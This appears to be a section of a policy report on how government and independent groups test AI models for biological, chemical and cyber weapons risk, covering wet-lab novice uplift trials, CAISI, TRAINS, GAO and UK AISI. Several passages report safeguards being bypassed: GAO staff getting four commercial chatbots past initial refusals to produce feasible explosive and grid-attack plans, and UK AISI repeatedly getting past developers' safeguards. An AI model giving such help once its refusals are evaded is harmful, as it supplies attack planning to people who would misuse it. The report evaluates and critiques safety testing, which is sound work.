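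The researchers dropped voice and video after trying them with volunteers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the volunteers found the interface distracting and mostly relied on text instructions. The model also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to ChatGPT o1, a text-based reasoning model, which seemed to solve these problems, although its long answers slowed people down.

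### Ten volunteers and a three-day task

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. The volunteers had three days to put a gene into *E. coli* bacteria, get the bacteria to produce proinsulin (the molecule from which the body makes insulin), and prepare a sample. The researchers then checked the samples for proinsulin. Anyone who failed got a second attempt.

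| Outcome | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Sample contained proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These figures come from the paper's table of individual results. Its text miscounts the control group's second attempts but reaches the same total.

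The ChatGPT group did better on all three measures, but only by one or two people. If the model had made no difference, a lead at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four on the first measure and one time in two on each of the others. Even if all five people with ChatGPT had finished within two attempts, the result would have been weak evidence, because three of the five people without it also finished. The researchers acknowledge that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift.

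They also helped anyone who got stuck, for instance by suggesting how to write another prompt. This let them observe more of the procedure but makes the success rates hard to interpret. The paper doesn't report how much help each group received, and a person working alone on a weapon would not have an expert to help. Two of the internet-only volunteers also appear to have started their second attempt from day two, while everyone else who tried again started from the beginning.

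Los Alamos National Laboratory's public account of the experiment, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), was more upbeat than the paper published five months later. It described non-experts learning, with AI guidance, to engineer bacteria to "produce and purify insulin", but gave no numbers and mentioned no comparison group. The paper reports proinsulin detection but no purification, and describes the results only as "consistent with" uplift.

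Several useful details remain unpublished, including the volunteers' ages and education, their conversations with ChatGPT and the number of mistakes each group made. Employees of a national laboratory may also be better than most people at following technical instructions, even if they have never done biology.

### What each side supplied

OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice, and Los Alamos supplied the laboratory, the volunteers, the experts who designed and supervised the work, and the ethics review. Los Alamos also paid for the study from its internal research budget, so OpenAI did not pay the people testing its models.

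Neither Los Alamos nor OpenAI mentions classified information in its account of the study, so the study drew on specialist skill and facilities but not on the kind of secret knowledge the NNSA used in its tests of Claude. Even the skill was fairly common. Jia, Bostock and Mak point out in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

Los Alamos could perhaps have made a rarer contribution by choosing a task that resembled a step at which real weapons projects had failed. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend basing such tests on an explicit threat model, but describe their own task only as a reasonable proxy for procedures that a malicious person might use. They don't report using any government knowledge of past weapons projects when choosing it.

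Both sides had reasons to work together besides the need for a laboratory. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given the national laboratories a role in testing models, and Los Alamos had set up a group to study AI risks. OpenAI gained a government partner for its safety work, six months before it announced its supercomputer deal with Los Alamos. No public evidence shows that the experiment led to that deal, but it may have helped OpenAI's relations with a future customer.

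There is also no public sign that the results changed a safeguard or a release. By the time the paper appeared in December 2025, OpenAI had already replaced o1 with newer models, including GPT-5. As a possible safeguard, the researchers suggested that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. Such refusals would inconvenience students, and anyone with bad intentions could probably find the manual or a video instead.

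### Active Site's trial with 153 novices

The best comparison is a trial that Active Site, a private research group, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet and 76 access to the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers turned off.

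Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on harmless versions of the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with no technical help from staff. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Active Site had registered its main measure of success in advance, so it could not pick a more favorable one afterwards.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

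The AI group did better on some individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

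The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not greatly improve novices' laboratory skills, but it doesn't rule out that they doubled the chance of success. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, and the much lower rate left them with too few successes to compare. The Los Alamos experiment had the opposite problem, because its task was so easy that most people managed it without AI.

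Biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters had expected a much clearer result, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. According to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that employs one of the trial's senior authors, the outcome led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

Their expectations were understandable, since AI can help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The participants and tasks were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the contrast supports OpenAI's original reason for wanting a laboratory test.

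### Whether OpenAI needed a national laboratory

According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. A national laboratory already employs many skilled staff, but Active Site recruited its own, and its trial was much more informative than the one at Los Alamos.

Active Site also took security advice from an outside board of experts in virology, biosecurity and national security, including the bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn. Private groups can therefore get some of the judgement a government laboratory offers, at least in unclassified form.

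The trial was not fully independent of the AI industry, because the Frontier Model Forum helped pay for it and had a representative on the board that authorised publication. A finding of little uplift suits the Forum's members. However, the advance registration and blind marking would have made it hard to bias the result, and Active Site published its analysis code.

OpenAI soon did other bench work without a national laboratory. It worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup, on *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025). Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes how GPT-5 proposed changes to a procedure for copying DNA, scientists tried them, and the model used the results to suggest further changes. The procedure became 79 times as efficient. Because skilled scientists carried out the model's ideas, the test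 provides little evidence about what novices could do with its help.

The Los Alamos experiment needed neither dangerous agents nor expert participants. A government laboratory would have a clearer advantage in tests that involve dangerous agents. It might also help with bench trials of expert teams, which METR expects to be much harder to run than trials of novices. Developers have mostly tested PhD-level experts on written plans rather than at the bench.

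### Why AI helped novices so little

Much of the advice the AI group received in Active Site's study was bad, which may help explain the result. Another possible explanation is that the participants lacked the tacit knowledge to make full use of good advice. Researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the group's AI conversations and laboratory notebooks, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports the results.

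They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them by hand. Choosing the pieces requires no manual skill, so a model should be able to help with it. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

The notebooks showed that many people had requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the manual part could have been as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. The higher figure may overstate how easy the manual work was, because people who made the right choices may also have been more capable in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that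 the others might have failed even with the right pieces and method.

Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they handle badly written prompts better. A new trial could therefore find more uplift even if novices' manual skills were the same. The Los Alamos result is an even weaker guide to current models, because o1 is older than most of the models Active Site used.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

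The RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that developers' safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. In their view, models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

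The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work, but we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed. Living cells are also less predictable than chemicals. The conversations with the models are even weaker evidence, because nobody had to carry out the instructions. Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, which Active Site's novices often could not do. This may explain how models could seem so capable to experts and still mislead beginners.

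By contrast, Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that risk assessments give tacit knowledge too little weight. In Olvera's view, people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship, including muscle memory and a feel for delicate procedures that they could not get from reading the entire internet.

People disagree partly because they use one term for very different skills. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, so inexperience offers less protection than people assume.

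Active Site's results partly support them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it requires tacit knowledge. Basic skills therefore seem easier to learn than Olvera suggests. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, even though Active Site had given them a working laboratory and the materials. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to obtain both, avoid attention and combine the steps into one project.

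Revill and Jefferson argue that advances in information and communications technology have made tacit knowledge less of a barrier. In Active Site's trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Watching someone do a procedure probably teaches things that written instructions can't, which would leave a text-based chatbot with less to add.

That makes the original Los Alamos plan worth trying again. The researchers gave up on voice and video because the technology worked badly at the time, but they still expected a useful AI laboratory assistant to need both. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, tests how well AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. It doesn't test whether an agent watching a beginner's hands could correct a mistake before it ruins the experiment.

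## US federal tests by CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

The Los Alamos experiment was a single study with one company. CAISI also runs a standing US government programme in which several developers submit new models for testing before release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has published very little about chemical and biological weapons. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews.

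### How the government divided the work

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 split the testing of AI models among agencies by type of risk, roughly matching which agencies held the relevant classified information. The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, became the AI companies' main point of contact and took on voluntary, unclassified tests, including those for biological and chemical weapons risks. The Energy Department was to lead on nuclear risk. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, was to run classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

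On 20 November 2024 the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs, to bring in specialists from other agencies. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The members planned to develop test methods together and to run joint risk assessments and red teaming on all the CBRN risks, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

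The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names the ten laboratories, including all three weapons laboratories. It doesn't list the NNSA as a separate member, although the NNSA oversees those three and was already testing Claude.

Membership in the taskforce doesn't show what a laboratory contributes. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state named an applied research psychologist and the head of its investment in generative AI as its two representatives (PNNL, 2024). Such people are useful for designing tests, since measuring how people use a model is partly a problem for psychologists. But the usual argument for involving a national laboratory is its knowledge of weapons, which these representatives would have to get from colleagues.

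By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST's notice doesn't list the agencies that joined more recently. The taskforce seems to have published no test results under its own name.

It is unclear whether the 2024 memorandum still applies. NIST updated its notice about TRAINS in May 2026 and kept a sentence that describes the taskforce as carrying out the memorandum's approach. This is weak evidence that the memorandum still applies, because NIST only added a paragraph to an old press release that still quotes the previous commerce secretary.

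The answer may not matter much in practice, because the division of labour has outlasted the administration that created it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name CAISI took in autumn 2026, assigns the centre to lead unclassified evaluations and focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples don't include nuclear or radiological weapons.

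### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements. The first were with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It can now put the same questions to unreleased models from five competing companies, which none of those companies could do.

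Under the agreements outlined in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers give CAISI access to models before release, often to versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies may join the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. The agreements also allow for tests in classified environments and after release.

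CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the Chinese model with three American ones: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For the tests of ability, CAISI reduced the American models' safeguards but did not remove them entirely, using versions without surrounding safeguards, such as classifiers, while leaving the models' trained refusals in place.

A weapons test run this way could make a capable model look weak, as SecureBio's trouble with GPT-5.5's refusals suggests. But the GLM-5.2 report did not cover a weapons test, and CAISI may well use helpful-only models when it runs one.

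A classified setting would probably benefit chemical and biological tests mainly by giving testers access to records of past state programmes and intelligence about current ones. Neither CAISI nor the developers appear to have described a test that used such material, so the provision for classified testing may still be largely unused for these weapons.

CAISI is also small. In April 2026 it had six technical teams, one of them for chemistry and biology, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A single laboratory trial on the scale of Active Site's would use nearly a fifth of CAISI's annual budget. The national laboratories could partly make up for this by lending staff and facilities, but they have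 other work, and no public document shows how much time they give to the taskforce.

### Published results on chemical and biological risk

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before release, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biological abilities. The results are of little use for judging current models, which are far more capable. The tests matter more as a precedent, because they showed that governments could examine an unreleased commercial model for biological risk and publish a report without losing the companies' cooperation.

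Anthropic's choice of a safety level for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is still the clearest case of a developer using the institutes' work. It is unclear how much their analysis influenced that decision, or whether it changed the outcome.

NIST's May 2026 announcement reported more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, which is a lot for a small office. But NIST didn't define an evaluation, so the number could include several tests of one model and tests done after release. It also didn't state how many dealt with chemical or biological weapons. NIST credits the agreements with encouraging voluntary improvements to products but gives no example.

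CAISI's most recent published biology results are in the GLM-5.2 report. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI asked it and several other models a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) often made its answers less detailed.

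These figures measure models' willingness to help rather than their ability. CAISI scored whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently invented a procedure would score as badly as one that gave a working one.

Refusals are close to the wrong thing to measure in an open-weight model because, as CAISI itself points out, anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove them. It matters more what the model can do without them. CAISI tested this for hacking by giving the model practical tasks. For biology, it published only scores on general science questions, and the report includes no test for chemical weapons. CAISI may have run practical tests for biology and chemical weapons and withheld the results.

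Another limitation is that NIST (2026) released the assessment on 17 July, a month after Z.ai had published the weights. CAISI can warn American developers before they release a model because it has voluntary agreements with them, but it can't do this for a Chinese model that anyone can already download.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The federal government took its most forceful action over a model's safeguards in June 2026. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, days after its release. In response, Anthropic disabled the model. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said officials feared users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks, bioweapons and other dangers. Ramkumar called it the first known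 case of the government telling a leading AI company that its model was not safe for the public.

Few details of the evidence were public, and no CAISI report has set them out. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether government testers got dangerous biological help from Fable 5 or whether officials were mainly worried about hacking. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so if someone had bypassed that block, other developers with similar classifiers would have needed to know.

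*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the government used export controls to force the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, which returned on 1 July. This makes the voluntary agreements look less voluntary, because a developer that gives CAISI a model without safeguards now knows that another part of the same department can take the product off the market. Some companies may respond by sharing more to stay on good terms, and others by sharing as little as they can.

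### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on testing AI models on 2 June, shortly before the ban. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to take the lead in creating two things within 60 days.

The first was a classified benchmark for models' advanced cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have reached it, after consulting other officials. The second was a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

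The order doesn't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it wouldn't cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. For general-purpose models this may matter less than it seems, because the strongest tend to be good at both, and a cyber threshold would probably catch many of them. A cyber threshold would not catch a specialised biological design tool that can't write an exploit.

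The order also shifted influence away from CAISI, since the Commerce Department, through NIST, is only one of the bodies the lead agencies must consult. In August the NSA's deputy director told a reporter that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA has great expertise in cyberattacks but no obvious expertise in pathogens, so someone else would still have to run the biological tests.

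By autumn 2026, federal testing looked roughly like this:

| Risk | Main federal tester | Setting | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | The Energy Department, through the NNSA | Classified | None |
| Chemical and biological | CAISI, with help from TRAINS | Unclassified, with classified tests possible | Joint tests with Britain in 2024; how readily some models answer sensitive biology questions |
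| Cyber | The NSA for the new benchmark; CAISI for unclassified tests | Both | Several CAISI comparisons; none from the NSA's benchmark |

The administration has kept even the voluntary framework's rules secret. It finalised them in August but had not released them a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September it reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for the records. In early November it nevertheless declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. These documents describe how the government works with companies, so they seem less likely than test questions to help someone build a weapon.

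### The reported order to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources and describes a White House fight over who should review models and how much the public should see. The instruction did not stop the tests. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) describes it as moving the results into internal government channels.

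Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 30 June in a letter to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the White House officials responsible for science policy and cybersecurity. Senator Budd's office (2026) argued in a statement that more published research from CAISI would help American developers of models and benchmarks compete. In the letter, Budd praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). His case for publication was national advantage rather than openness for its own sake. His support suggests that the administration's opponents aren't the only people who favor publication.

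The GLM-5.2 assessment came out 17 days after Budd's letter, so the halt was not complete. Officials may have exempted reports on foreign models, or allowed CAISI to finish work it had already begun. The assessment was still the latest news item on CAISI's page in late November. In early November ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

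If the exception was deliberate, the public would mostly see findings that make American models look good. The GLM-5.2 report showed that American models refuse more sensitive biology questions than a Chinese rival, but not what the American models could do for someone who got past their refusals.

CAISI has also lost some of its independence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then, CAISI had no permanent leader. The director hired in April had lost the job within days, and the replacement had resigned after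 a few months.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings, including those about bioweapons, to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. With more money, CAISI could run better tests, but the public would still have no way of knowing whether a political official had changed the conclusions.

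### The case for secrecy

Mahasenan reports that the administration worries published findings could expose sensitive information about advanced models, which hostile actors could misuse. There are other good reasons for some secrecy. A benchmark loses much of its value once developers can train on its questions. Companies are also likely to share more, including unreleased models, if they trust the government to protect their trade secrets, and the June order promises that protection.

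These reasons justify withholding the questions, the transcripts and any weakness that a developer has not yet fixed, but they are much less persuasive for withholding a report's general conclusions. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI published how often models answered its biological questions, but not the questions themselves. Developers reveal much more about their own products. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how their models compare with human experts on biological tasks, so a short government statement on the same models would tell an attacker little new.

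Secrecy could also weaken the voluntary system it is meant to protect. Companies participate partly because it reflects well on them, and an unpublished test brings them less credit. Mahasenan notes that critics regard public reports as an important check on developers because participation is voluntary. Without such reports, a company could mention in its system card that the government had tested its model, and readers would not know whether the results were reassuring or alarming.

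### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts that the new cyber benchmark will stay classified but objects to who controls it. Under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation, a policy research group founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, argues that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes, which weakens the framework's credibility.

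The NSA could make an ordinary testing mistake that nobody outside the agency would be able to notice. For example, if it set the threshold using tasks that a model had seen in training, the model would seem more capable than it was, and the NSA would designate it as covered. Testers could also underestimate a model by prompting it badly, which would be just as hard to spot and more dangerous.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They already have secure buildings, cleared technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Cleared federal agencies would still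 make the final decision.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", an organisation with early access to covered models. It acknowledges that another layer of assessment would take time and money but considers this manageable.

This would help more with technical errors than with independence. The centres depend on government funding, and the Defense Department includes the NSA, so an assessor might hesitate to tell its main customer that a benchmark was badly designed. Still, a second team with access to the classified material would clearly be better than none, especially if it had to put its disagreements in writing.

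The same arrangement could work for weapons risks. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are themselves federally funded centres and have much of the relevant knowledge. But the weapons laboratories belong to the NNSA, so asking one of them to check the NNSA's nuclear tests would be close to asking the agency to check itself. For biology the government has more choice, because a laboratory that had not helped with a CAISI test could review it, perhaps with university scientists who hold clearances.

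### The Government Accountability Office's test

While CAISI was publishing almost nothing, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published its own tests of chatbots. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, became public on 18 November 2026. In the spring, GAO staff had covertly used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks. All four produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours.

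After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, one with a conventional explosive and one with an attack on the electrical grid. Two of the chatbots produced plans for each. GAO did not test for CBRN weapons, so the results can't show whether the same products would help with a pathogen or a nuclear device. Developers have built extra protection for those topics, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and may put less effort into blocking help with ordinary explosives.

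GAO's covert test offers some evidence about safeguards in general. In every case the chatbots resisted at first, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO got around this with common techniques. The test shows what a member of the public can get from the finished product, whereas CAISI reduces the safeguards to find out what a model can do. A regulator would want both kinds of test, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one whose safeguards are easy to evade.

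GAO's own staff judged the plans, using research, surveillance and interviews with experts. These methods are a reasonable way to check whether a target exists and whether a plan makes sense, but they provide weaker evidence that an attack would succeed. GAO's summary doesn't specify how many experts took part or whether they assessed the plans independently.

GAO also found that the information was not new, but that the chatbots combined it into a plan in hours instead of weeks or months. The summary mentions no group that tried the same task without AI, so this uplift is estimated rather than measured. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

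GAO's way of publishing is a useful model for CAISI. GAO named the four products but identified each product's results only by letter, and it assigned the letters and scenarios at random, as Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains. Because all four failed, the public learned that none was reliably safe, but not which was most useful for which attack. The companies' officials generally responded that they would keep improving safety.

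The same approach would be harder to use for CBRN weapons. GAO could interview qualified biologists, but surveillance could not show whether a modified organism would behave as a chatbot predicted. Nuclear experts could not explain their conclusions publicly.

GAO could still help by auditing other agencies' tests, since it already examines the nuclear weapons programme and has staff with clearances. Congress could ask it to review the unpublished work of both CAISI and the NNSA.

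## Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Britain gave most of its testing of AI models to UK AISI, an institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that hires its own scientists, whereas the United States divided the work among several agencies. UK AISI has published far more than CAISI about what models can do in chemistry and biology. Its clearest effect on developers has been on their safeguards against misuse. In 2025 it repeatedly got past OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, and both companies changed their systems as a result. The public record doesn't show that UK AISI needed government secrets to get past them.

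### The institute's staff and partners

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers.

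The AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team includes virologists, bacteriologists, biosecurity experts, behavioural scientists and software engineers, according to its 2026 job advert *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. A private tester such as SecureBio could hire most of these people too.

The main outside source of expertise seems to be the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a Ministry of Defence laboratory that researches defence against chemical and biological weapons. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary at the time, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's experts worked closely with Dstl to assess models' "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning skills useful for both legitimate research and weapons. Kyle also named the National Cyber Security Centre, which specialises in computer security, and the "national security community",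 without listing its agencies. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, names the same partners and is no more specific.

Little else is public about Dstl's role. Its scientists might write questions, mark answers, explain how past weapons programmes failed or lend their laboratories, but neither Kyle nor the institute has said which. The job advert mentions Dstl and the UK Health Security Agency only as places where a strong candidate might have worked.

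Most of the institute's jobs require only basic checks, but the advertised job requires Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain uses for regular access to Top Secret information. The team also expects to work more closely with the security services over the following year than it ever has. So some of its work probably draws on intelligence, although the advert doesn't describe how.

The institute's published priorities don't include nuclear or radiological weapons. Britain has not disclosed any equivalent of the NNSA's tests of Claude.

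### Comparisons with human experts

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, reported that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. That May it released partial results for five models, identified only by colours such as red and purple. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers could not tell which models these were or whether they were the latest versions.

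The AI Security Institute published its fullest results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. The institute wrote two private test sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. It also tested troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has gone wrong.

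| Test | Experts' score | Best models' score | When a model first beat the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | About 61% | Early 2024 |
| Biology troubleshooting in writing | 44% | About 83% | Mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts | Mid-2025 |

The models' scores in the table are estimates, because the institute reported by what percentage the best models outscored the experts. A model that did 60% better than experts who scored 38% would have scored about 61%.

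These leads are large, but the experts may not have been the best suited to every question. The institute recruited people with PhDs or equivalent professional experience, giving four or more years in biosecurity policy as an example. A policy specialist may not know why a cell culture has died. AI models also marked the troubleshooting answers, and the institute is still working on how to check the quality of such marking.

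OpenAI's tests from the same period show that whether AI is better than PhD scientists at troubleshooting depends heavily on the choice of questions and experts. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025), none of the models tested matched the median score of 19 PhD scientists on 108 written questions about flawed laboratory procedures, although UK AISI had seen a model beat its own experts at written troubleshooting a year earlier. The pattern was reversed for questions with images. OpenAI found that even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, beat the average human score on a set of virology questions, while UK AISI didn't see a model beat its experts until mid-2025.

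UK AISI also had models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI markers scored each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant it lacked at least one essential component. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute then had some of these protocols tried in a laboratory, which confirmed that they could work. The laboratory results are stronger evidence than the scores alone, although the institute didn't publish how many protocols it tried or how many failed.

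In the same tests, models could find the genetic sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA widely used in genetic engineering, but they struggled to complete the design, for example by putting the pieces in the wrong order. This was true of models released up to October 2025, and current models may well do better.

### Studies with novices

In a UK AISI study of uplift, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some using leading AI models and others using only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for the people with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

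The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so it doesn't mean that people with AI were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, their odds were 0.25. The AI group's odds would then be about 1.18, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times as high. If half the internet group succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 82%, about 1.6 times as high. The institute's discussion of the result doesn't give either group's success rate, so readers can't tell how much the model helped in practical terms.

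Even the low end of the confidence interval is a substantial effect, but it applies to writing instructions rather than following them. The result is compatible with Active Site's trial, in which AI did not help novices on the main measure of laboratory work, because a novice who can get a good protocol from a model in seconds may still be unable to carry it out.

The institute has run its own laboratory studies with novices, but has published much less about them. It reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers and didn't compare these novices with others who lacked a model. Persistence could also explain the second finding, since persistent people are likely to ask more questions and to do better anyway.

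These studies could help settle whether Active Site's result still holds for newer models. In December 2025 the institute said it aimed to release more of this work, but its list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, still showed no such study in November 2026.

### The work with OpenAI in 2025

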